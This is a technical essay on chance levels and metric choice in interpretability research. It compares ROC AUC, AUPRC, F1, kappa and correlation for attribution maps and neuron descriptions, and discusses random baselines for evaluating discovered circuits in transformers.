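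AUPRC stays at 0.45 because the border pixels rank below every object pixel, so they don't change precision at any threshold that contributes to the score. But the border also shrinks the target to 1% of the image, which lowers the chance level from 0.04 to 0.01. AUPRC reported as a multiple of chance would rise from 11 to 45, so the easy background still inflates that result by lowering the baseline.

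For a fixed image and target, the choice between ROC area and precision-recall area can change which ranking scores higher only when the two rankings' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich prove that one ROC curve lies on or above another everywhere if and only if the same is true of the precision-recall curves. When the curves cross, the two areas can give very different comparisons. In Davis and Goadrich's example, with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones, the first ranking puts just over half of the positives at the very top and scatters the rest. The second puts few positives at the top but ranks nearly all of them fairly high.

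| | ROC AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Second ranking | 0.875 | 0.038 |
| Random ranking | 0.5 | about 0.01 |

An attribution map like the first ranking would highlight half of the object sharply and miss the rest. One like the second would put a wide halo around the object. Most people reading heatmaps would probably prefer the sharp map, because they look at the brightest areas. A researcher who can't miss any relevant region might prefer the halo.

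McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common advice to use AUPRC whenever the positive class is rare. They show how the two areas treat false positives. In the notation used here:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *t*) × average of (FPR / *q*)

FPR is the false-positive rate. Both averages are taken over the target pixels, with the threshold set at each pixel's score in turn. ROC AUC weights every false positive equally. AUPRC divides the FPR by the fraction of pixels flagged, so a background pixel near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down.

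If the top-ranked pixel in the example image is background and the second is on the object, swapping them raises AUPRC by 0.00125. Swapping a similar pair at ranks 1,000 and 1,001 raises it by only 0.0000007, about 1/1,800 as much. Either swap raises ROC AUC by 0.00000026.

When a background pixel ranks just above a target pixel, the gain in AUPRC from swapping them depends on both their rank and how many target pixels rank above them. McDermott and colleagues' theorem that correcting a higher-ranked mistake always raises AUPRC more is therefore too strong. Suppose the top ten pixels are background, the next nine are target, and then come one background pixel and one target pixel. Swapping the pixels at ranks 20 and 21 raises AUPRC more than twice as much as swapping those at ranks 10 and 11. The theorem's conclusion holds wherever precision falls or stays level down the ranking, as it does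 for most useful maps.

They advise choosing the metric by purpose. ROC AUC suits comparisons with no particular use in mind, and cases where misses do serious harm. AUPRC suits retrieval, where somebody will act only on the top of the list and false positives are a serious problem. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that recommended AUPRC for rare classes. Of these, 167 cited no source for the recommendation, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, who favour the precision-recall curve for skewed data but never argue that the area under it is the better score.

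The dispute is partly about two uses of a score. Saito and Rehmsmeier worry that readers will take a high ROC AUC to mean that most flagged cases are correct. McDermott and colleagues reply that how high a score is doesn't matter when researchers only want to compare models. Researchers use interpretability benchmarks to rank methods, but they also present the winning score as evidence that the method works. The warning about ROC AUC on small targets still applies to this second use.

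McDermott and colleagues also found that AUPRC can favour whichever group has the higher positive rate. They simulated two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picked the best of several random changes to a model's ranking. Picking by ROC AUC improved the ranking within both groups together, while picking by AUPRC improved it within the 5% group and made it worse within the 1% group. On four real datasets, where the groups' rates were much closer, the effect was mild and sometimes absent.

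This matters for benchmarks that pool the pixels of all images into one curve, as the localization study did. Images with large objects then act like the 5% group, so the pooled AUPRC may favor methods that do well on large objects. Calculating AUPRC for each image avoids this problem, but the chance level then differs between images again.

### Rescaling precision and recall

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, build the chance level into the curve itself. They start from the map that flags everything, which has the highest F1 of any map that flags at random. A map with precision or recall below *t* has a lower F1 than this baseline, so they measure both from *t* upwards:

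precision gain = (precision − *t*) / ((1 − *t*) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − *t*) / ((1 − *t*) × recall)

Each gain is 0 when its precision or recall equals *t* and 1 when it is perfect. The extra division by precision or recall puts the gains on a harmonic scale, which is how F1 combines precision and recall. The average of the two gains is the F1 gain, which equals 0.5 for the map that flags everything, whatever the target size.

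The rescaling separates results with the same raw F1. An F1 of 0.5 becomes an F1 gain of 0.96 on the 400-pixel object, far above the 0.5 baseline for flagging everything. On a target that fills 30% of the image, it becomes 0.57, barely above that baseline. Flach and Kull's formula implies that precision gain equals 1 minus the ratio of the false-positive rate to recall, so a method with fixed error rates has the same precision gain on targets of every size. In the example with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, it is 0.94 throughout.

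Recall gain doesn't share this property. For the same method, it falls from 0.999 when the target covers 1% of the image to 0.89 when it covers half. The F1 gain of a method with fixed error rates therefore still changes with target size. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* derives how precision, F-scores and the two gains depend on the ratio of positives to negatives, so researchers can predict these shifts.

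A bigger practical drawback is that good results on small targets get similar gains. On the 400-pixel object, maps with an F1 of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 have F1 gains of 0.875, 0.958 and 1. The first map puts three quarters of its flags in the wrong place, but its gain looks close to perfect. The scale shows clearly whether a map beats the baseline but is much less useful for judging how good the map is.

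The area under the gain curve also excludes every cut at which recall is below *t*. On the 400-pixel object, that leaves out only the first 16 hits. On a target that fills 30% of the image, it leaves out every cut that includes less than 30% of the object, so a map could have its brightest pixels in the wrong place without lowering its score.

Flach and Kull ranked 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks to see how often the choice of area matters. AUPRC and the area under the gain curve gave different winners in 24% of the tasks, AUPRC and ROC AUC in 29%, and the gain area and ROC AUC in 22%. The full rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.95 or 0.96, so many of the changes at the top were probably between models that were close on either score. Still, in a benchmark with a single winner, the choice of area could change the winner about a quarter of the time.

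### Keeping the counts visible

Each of these areas reduces a curve to one number, and the ROC curve itself omits the target size because it plots rates instead of counts. Pontius and Si introduced the total operating characteristic in 2014 to keep the counts. Pontius calls it more informative than the ROC curve in *Metrics That Make a Difference* (2022), and his students have written free software that draws it.

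The horizontal axis is the number of pixels flagged, and the vertical axis is the number of those on the target. Each threshold gives one point. Two straight lines show the most hits that any map could have. The first rises by one hit per flag until it reaches the target's full size, and the second runs flat from there. A diagonal from the origin to the top right corner shows the average for random scatter. For the example map, the points and these two references are:

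| Pixels flagged | Hits | Average for random scatter | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 16 | 400 |
| 1,200 | 300 | 48 | 400 |
| 2,500 | 360 | 100 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

A reader can recover the whole confusion table from any point on the curve. At 1,200 flags, the map has 300 hits, so it has 900 false positives, 100 misses and 8,700 true negatives. The point's horizontal distance from 400 flags, here 800, is the quantity disagreement in pixels. The plot also shows that the target is small, because the flat line starts only 4% of the way across.

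The plot also shows the effect of the threshold rule. A top-25% rule flags 2,500 pixels on every map. At that point the example map's flags cover 90% of the object, but most of them are wrong. A rule that flags as many pixels as the target contains flags 400 on every map. A threshold set at a fixed value or a share of the total score can flag different numbers of pixels on two maps, and the plot would show how much of the difference in the maps' scores comes from that.

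Reducing the curve to its area would bring back the earlier problem. The curve lies between the most and the fewest hits possible, and the share of the space between these limits that falls under the curve is exactly the ROC AUC, which a plain border would inflate in the same way.

The method works best for a single map, which is what land-change researchers usually have. An attribution benchmark has hundreds of images with targets of different sizes, so their counts don't fit on one set of axes. Converting every count to a share of its own target and background would put the images on the same axes, but it would produce an ordinary ROC curve. A practical compromise is to group the images by target size and draw one average curve for each group, with both axes as shares of the image.

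The diagonal is still the weakest null, so the plot should also include the curve of a stronger control, such as a central blob.

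## How do rare concepts distort scores for neuron descriptions?

Researchers test a neuron description by comparing the inputs that make the neuron fire with the inputs that match the description. The base rate, the share of inputs that contain the concept, takes the place of target size.

Base rates can be tiny. Each class in the ImageNet photo collection accounts for about 0.1% of the images. Features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to split a model's activity into many rarely active parts, fire even less often. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of text excerpts that activate any one feature below 0.01%.

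### A description that is twice as broad as it should be

Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each study uses a metric to compare two lists with one entry per input. One list records how strongly the unit responded, and the other records whether the concept is present. The studies differ in their metric, their inputs, and whether they compare whole inputs, pixels or words. They also get the concept labels from different sources, such as an existing dataset, paid raters, another model, or images generated from the description.

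The description predicts the unit's activity, so recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. Many studies show raters only the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad.

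Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and these are exactly the inputs that contain some concept. One description covers those 100 inputs and 100 others. A second covers 50 of the 100 and no others. A third covers 200 inputs chosen at random.

| Score | Twice as broad | Half as broad | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.9970 |
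| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0007 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of silent inputs that the description leaves out. The broad description wrongly covers 100 of the 99,900 silent inputs, which lowers its score by only 0.0005, even though the neuron is silent on half of the inputs it covers. For a yes-or-no description, ROC AUC equals balanced accuracy. Both metrics have a chance level of 0.5 at every base rate, but that doesn't make them sensitive to errors on rare concepts.

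### Testing 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into two tests. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of a unit's correct concept labels, which simulates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which simulates a description that is too broad.

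A good metric should fall both times. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The researchers ran the tests on real units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly, with base rates from 0.01% to about 50%.

A further test used units whose concept the researchers already knew, mostly output units trained to recognize a particular class or word. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description, ranked all the pairs, and calculated the AUPRC of that ranking, with the correct pairs as positives. Random scores would get close to 0. The table shows averages on real units for most of the metrics:

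| Metric | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Known concepts (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.798 |
| ROC AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.765 |
| ROC AUC, with the unit predicting the concept | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
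| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation on top-activating and random inputs | 88% | 60% | 0.661 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |

Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU passed both label tests. Most of the failures occurred because the concepts were rare. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy fell, as it should, for all units on a bird dataset where every concept appears in at least 5% of the images. On two GPT-2 language models, it fell for only about 10% of units.

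Real concepts don't gain or lose labels at random, so the researchers repeated the tests on an ImageNet model using broader and narrower categories from the WordNet dictionary. The same five metrics passed.

Some of these results depend on the pass mark, which requires a score to fall by more than 0.001. When the number of positive labels for a rare concept doubles, balanced accuracy falls by about half the concept's base rate. If classes are equally common, that is 0.0005 for an ImageNet class and 0.0014 for one of the 365 classes in Places365. Balanced accuracy therefore fell far enough to pass for 99% of output units on Places365 but only 24% on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues answer that with a lower pass mark, balanced accuracy would still fail on rarer concepts, whereas F1 falls by a third for a perfectly matched unit at any base rate.

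The averages for F1 and IoU also obscure a bad result. On the Places365 output units, they fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. The likely cause is the cut-off for counting a unit as firing. Suppose a unit counts as firing on only five inputs, all among the 100 that contain the concept, which gives an F1 of 0.095. If deleting half the labels leaves three of the five labelled, F1 rises to 0.109, and if it leaves two, F1 falls to 0.073. The cut-off is far too strict for the concept, so F1 is about as likely to rise as to fall.

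In the known-concept test, recall and F1 both scored 0.999 when the only candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adding 400 broader categories, such as groups of related animals, and units for them lowered recall to 0.083, balanced accuracy to 0.746 and F1 to 0.876. Correlation held up best, at 0.940. A metric that ignores breadth may therefore score well until the candidates include concepts that contain one another.

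On average, though, F1 beat precision and balanced accuracy by less than 0.02 in this test, and balanced accuracy beat F1 on both GPT-2 models. A metric that fails a label test can still be useful for picking the best description from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues also acknowledge that the known units may differ from the hidden units that researchers most want to describe.

Cosine similarity has a separate flaw in that its score can change when a constant is added to every activation, even though this changes nothing important about the unit. In one setting, adding 1 cut the known-concept score from 0.90 to 0.04. The score for correlation stayed the same because correlation subtracts the average first.

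### Sensitivity and a fixed chance level

Passing both label tests doesn't mean that a metric corrects for chance. The next table keeps the description that is twice as broad as it should be and changes how often the unit fires:

| Unit fires on | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Chance F1 | Kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of inputs | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
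| 10% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 49.9% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the description covers 99.8% of all inputs and is nearly worthless, yet F1 is still 0.67. IoU is 0.50 in every row for the same reason. Both metrics are sensitive to breadth on rare concepts, but their chance levels change with the base rate. Balanced accuracy has a fixed chance level but is insensitive to breadth on rare concepts. Kappa and correlation avoid both problems, since they are 0 for random descriptions at any base rate and fall clearly in every row. Kappa wasn't among the 18 metrics, but it would pass both label tests on the simulated units.

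Kappa still depends on prevalence, and so does correlation. In Foody's example of a classifier with error rates fixed at 10%, correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.26 as prevalence drops from 50% to 1%. Average scores for two groups of units therefore aren't comparable if one group fires much more often.

For rare concepts, kappa is almost the same as F1, so it improves on F1 only for common ones. Kappa also needs a cut-off for when a neuron counts as firing, and a bad cut-off can limit the score of a correct description. Correlation can use the raw activations instead, which is probably the best reason to prefer it.

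Correlation with raw activations also favors descriptions that cover only a unit's strongest responses. If a unit fires on 100 inputs, 90 with strength 1 and ten with strength 10, a description of all 100 has a correlation of 0.58, while a description of only the ten strongest has 0.96. This bias is reasonable if strong responses affect the network most, but it is misleading if the description is meant to cover every input on which the unit fires.

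### The largest concept Network Dissection could detect

Network Dissection counts a unit as firing only in the top 0.5% of its activations, and this fixed cut-off limits the concepts it can detect. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector only if its IoU was above 0.04. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, kept both thresholds.

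If the unit fires on 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers a larger share *t*, IoU can't exceed 0.005 / *t*. This ceiling drops below 0.04 once the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. Below that size, the same cut-off asks for very different precision, here meaning the share of firing pixels that show the concept:

| Concept's share of pixels | Chance IoU | Highest possible IoU | Firing pixels that must show the concept |
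|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | Impossible |

An IoU of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level for any single concept, so the cut-off isn't as lax as it looks. (Choosing the best of more than 1,000 concepts for each unit makes a lucky match likelier.)

The ceiling is less strict for many concepts because of how Bau and colleagues counted pixels. They set the 0.5% cut-off over the whole collection, but summed the overlaps only over images with a label in the concept's category, such as texture or object part. A texture unit that fires mostly in images with texture labels can therefore fire on well over 0.5% of the counted pixels. They also enlarged each coarse activation map before applying the cut-off, which can slightly change the share of pixels above it.

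Colors get almost no such relief, because every pixel in every image has one of eleven color names. The average color therefore covers 9% of the pixels, and a perfect detector for it would have an IoU of only about 0.055. Essentially no neuron could count as a detector for a color that covers more than 12.5%.

In one network, raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 37% of the units they found interpretable in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure to the limited color and texture concepts in their collection. Units in early layers often respond to color, so the ceiling on scores for common colors could also have contributed.

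### Balanced samples hide broad descriptions

Labeling every input takes a lot of compute, so many studies of language models score a description on a small sample, half top-activating inputs and half random ones. A second model reads the description and predicts the activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues note that this sampling is biased but takes little compute.

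Oikarinen and colleagues tested sampling with 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs. In the running example, the broad description wrongly covers 100 of 100,000 inputs, so about 97.5% of the time the 25 random inputs will include none of them and the description will look perfect. In the simulation with this base rate, doubling the labels noticeably lowered the score in only 2.7% of runs. When correlation was computed on all inputs, it dropped noticeably in every run.

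Paulo and colleagues proposed a simpler task called detection, which has since become common for SAE features. A language model reads the description and predicts which texts in a mixed set activate the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses ten activating and ten non-activating texts per feature and reports ROC AUC, which is 0.5 at chance.

Suppose a feature fires on 0.01% of texts, and its description fits all of those but also fits 1% of texts overall. Only one in a hundred matching texts activates the feature. Yet a scorer that follows the description when comparing activating texts with ten random ones would get a perfect ROC AUC about 90% of the time, because the random texts usually include no false match. Using more random texts makes the estimate steadier, but the average ROC AUC stays at 0.995.

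Researchers can convert the results back to the true base rate *t*:

precision = *t* × recall / (*t* × recall + (1 − *t*) × false-match rate)

The false-match rate is the share of non-activating texts that fit the description. This rate is hard to measure from a small sample. If 50 random texts contain no false matches, the rate could still be nearly 6%, which for this feature would mean a precision of 0.2%.

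*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses up to 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature, and adds up to 50 harder texts in which the feature doesn't fire but a similar one does. These harder texts are more likely to expose a description that is too broad, but they are a deliberately unusual sample, so the false-match rate on them can't go into the formula.

Small samples also make it hard to tell which features have good descriptions. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated their scoring with different random draws of activating texts. They measured the overlap (IoU) between the ten best features from each draw and divided it by the chance level, which is *k* / (2*N* − *k*) for two random lists of *k* features out of *N*. For detection, the overlap was near or below chance on both models they tested. Their reporting checklist covers the choice of activating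 examples, but not how often a feature fires or how researchers chose the inactive texts, both of which readers would need to estimate precision.

### Generated images and newer practice

Generated inputs cause a similar problem in work on image models. The CoSy benchmark generates images from a description and checks whether they activate the unit more than random photographs do. If the description is "black cat" and the unit fires on all cats, the generated images will activate it strongly. Only a few of the random photographs show other cats, so the description's failure to cover them barely lowers the score.

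CoSy's two metrics, mean activation difference and a ROC AUC in which the unit predicts the concept, both failed the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that insensitivity to missing labels is useful in one way, because nobody has checked the control photographs for the concept. They suggest using generated images only to measure precision, measuring recall on real inputs, and combining the two scores into F1.

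Later papers follow this advice unevenly. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing units in image models, uses CoSy's two metrics. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports scores on generated images and correlation on real ones, and *NeuronScope* (2026) uses correlation on held-out text. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses correlation and AUPRC in its experiments, but also ROC AUC and mean activation difference.

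### What correlation costs

Correlation over all inputs needs a concept label for every input. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimates that using three raters per image would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. Rating a small uniform sample doesn't work for rare concepts, because the sample may not contain the concept.

They address this with importance sampling. They use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contain the concept, and mostly pick images where that estimate and the unit's activation suggest a large contribution to the correlation. They then weight each image to correct for its chance of being selected, which top-and-random sampling does not do. Importance sampling reached similar accuracy to uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

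Rater mistakes also distort the scores. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept in 100 of 100,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 images and wrongly mark about 13,000. Even a perfect description would then have a correlation of about 0.07. A majority vote of three raters raises this only to about 0.14, if their mistakes are independent.

The researchers therefore combined the ratings by Bayes' rule, starting from either a low probability that the concept is present or SigLIP's estimate. This cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five, and the estimated cost of their full comparison fell from $108,000 to $720.

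In that comparison, Linear Explanations gave the best descriptions overall, beating newer methods that use language models to write the description. It describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Two of the same researchers developed Linear Explanations, and one version learns from SigLIP's labels. SigLIP also guides the sampling and can supply the starting probabilities, so a check with a different model would make the result more convincing.

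## What is the chance level for a circuit, a probe or a learned feature?

Circuit researchers often measure agreement by counting the connections, or edges, that two circuits share. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges and each circuit contains 50 of them. Two circuits picked at random would share 2.5 edges on average (50 × 50 / 1,000), and their average IoU would be about 0.026.

The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible overlap. For circuits of *a* and *b* edges in a network of *N* edges, the probability of sharing exactly *k* is

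C(*a*, *k*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *k*) / C(*N*, *b*),

where C(*x*, *y*) is the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*. The hypergeometric test adds up these probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one:

| Edges shared, out of 50 | IoU | Probability of sharing at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.00009 |
| 25 | 0.33 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

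An overlap of six edges would be significant at the usual 5% level, although 44 of the 50 edges in each circuit differ. A significant overlap only rules out random picking, so readers also need the IoU to judge how similar the circuits are.

Chance overlap is higher for attention heads than for edges, because a network has far fewer heads. The published circuit for the Mary-and-John task contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A random set of 26 heads would share 4.7 heads with it on average, which gives an IoU of about 0.10.

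### Benchmarks with a known circuit

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three discovery methods with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. The paper scored each method by ROC AUC over attention heads, for which chance is 0.5, and its own method averaged 0.97. As with small objects in images, a method can have a high ROC AUC on a small circuit even when many of its picks are wrong.

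Hsu and colleagues call the hand-made circuits an imperfect reference. A correct circuit can even be scored as wrong because it differs from the reference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. If the reference lists only A, a method that finds B gets an IoU of 0, which is lower than the average score from choosing nodes by coin flip.

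*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by planting the circuit. The benchmark consists of 86 small transformers, 85 of them based on programs that a tool called Tracr can compile directly into a transformer's weights. Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new transformers to carry out the same steps. During training, they replaced the activation of a component in the circuit with its value on another input and rewarded the network when its output changed as the program's would. They did the same to components outside the circuit and rewarded the network when its output did not change. This discourages a hidden second route like node B.

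Planted circuits are in small networks, where lucky guesses are more common. If three of a network's ten components form the circuit, a random guess of three has a 1 in 120 chance of being entirely right. Testing methods on many networks makes up for this. Gupta and colleagues compared two methods on 16 networks. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, beat a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison of the same methods had been much less clear.

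Mueller and colleagues include one planted circuit in their benchmark, MIB, and score methods on it by ROC AUC over edges. The ordinary language models in MIB have no known correct circuit, so for them the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

### Scores that cover every circuit size

MIB's measure of behaviour is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

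Here *m* measures how much higher the network scores the right answer than the answer that would fit a contrasting input. The empty circuit is the model with all its components ablated, which means their activations are replaced. MIB replaces them with activations from the contrasting input. The formula resembles a correction for chance because it gives the empty circuit 0 and the full model 1. But a random circuit contains some working edges, so its average faithfulness need not be 0.

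Faithfulness also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and calculate two areas. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. A circuit can outperform the full model, for example by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. This raises CPR but worsens CMD.

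Mueller and colleagues write that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network, but we can calculate a rough floor. Every method has a faithfulness of 1 at 100% of the edges, and the benchmark joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% of the edges would therefore still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. So a CPR of 0.25 is a poor result, even though the scale seems to start at 0.

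The areas also give little weight to small circuits, because 80% of the axis covers circuits with more than a fifth of the edges. If one method reached full faithfulness with 1% of the edges and another needed 10%, their areas would differ by less than 0.1. Researchers who mainly want small circuits should look at the left end of the curve as well as the area.

Other teams have since competed on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

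### Random circuits of the same size

Tests against random circuits of equal size go back to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024). They tested six published circuits, two from compiled Tracr networks and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Those four are the Mary-and-John, greater-than, induction and docstring circuits. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, the induction circuit continues a repeated phrase, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

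Three strict tests compare each circuit with an ideal one. The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The network's performance with the circuit removed should be unrelated to the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should matter more than edges from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Removal destroys the ability | No unnecessary edges |
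|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, without making either much less faithful. The passes also need some caution, because a circuit passes the first two tests when the researchers fail to detect a problem. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, and the researchers didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

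Two looser tests use random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by combining random walks from the network's input to its output until it had the required number of edges. They drew 100 of these circuits to test whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of all circuits built this way. To show this at the 5% significance level, the published circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

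The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Large random circuits may lose because they lack a single essential edge, which would make the 90% result less impressive. If a circuit needs all of its 50 edges, a uniform random draw of 90% of the model's edges includes every one of them only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). A published circuit with many essential edges therefore has an advantage on this test. Shi and colleagues' curves fit this explanation, since random circuits did better at the sizes where they were more likely to contain the whole published circuit.

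The second looser test compares the damage from removing a published circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four published circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could also include edges from the published one, removing the docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random circuit.

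Replacing the activations of the Mary-and-John or greater-than circuit with those from a contrasting input did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations in the same way. This didn't happen when the researchers set the activations to zero instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

Hsu and colleagues ran the faithfulness test on their own circuits. They report that these circuits beat 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained about 60% of the model's components, but they repeated the sampling only ten times. If that means ten random circuits at each size, even beating all ten would not establish the 80% figure at the 5% level, because a circuit that beats exactly 80% of random circuits would beat all ten 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

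### Seventy-five circuits against 100 random sets

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the input, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. In each model, they ran the extraction three times on words from each of four frequency bands and three times on a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets.

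This is easy to beat because the researchers drew the edges uniformly, without requiring them to connect. Edges that don't form a path from input to output can't carry the information the task needs. In the largest model, ACDC kept about 2.8% of the edges, and a random draw of that size would include any given three-edge path about once in 46,000 times.

Even edges that look important individually can fail to form a working circuit. EAP-IG, the type of method with the best average result on MIB, ranks edges one by one. When limited to the number of edges ACDC kept, it recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy on the four larger models, while ACDC recovered 79–99%. Shi and colleagues' random walks are a fairer null because they always produce connected paths.

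The random sets also need the same evaluation rule as the circuit. Most circuit studies restore every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the method had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser rule can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It would also help random sets. In the largest model, a random 2.8% of the edges would include at least one from about nine in ten components. Restoring all of those components' outgoing edges would bring back about 98% of the network, so a circuit could hardly beat a random set.

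The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. A circuit that beats all *B* random sets has a p-value of 1 / (*B* + 1), or 0.0099 for 100 draws. A Bonferroni correction for 75 tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, requires a p-value of 0.05 / 75, or 0.00067. Reaching that takes at least 1,499 draws for each circuit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results. All 75 circuits would pass it with 100 draws, since every p-value is below 0.05. More draws would hardly change that conclusion, but they matter more when only a few circuits out of many have low p-values.

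Some researchers instead report a z-score, which has no such limit. CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, reports both a z-score and the ratio of the circuit's score to the random average. But a z-score converts to a p-value only if the random scores follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, which is doubtful when most random circuits score close to zero. The ratio is also unstable when the random average is near zero, and the toolkit replaces it with a warning flag when that average is zero or negative. The toolkit's second control is more useful. It selects the same number of components by the size of their weights, so it uses information about the model but none about the task.

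### The right baseline for comparing two circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured the IoU between pairs of circuits. The chance level in this table comes from the average circuit sizes:

| Model | Edges kept | Chance IoU | Two runs, same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
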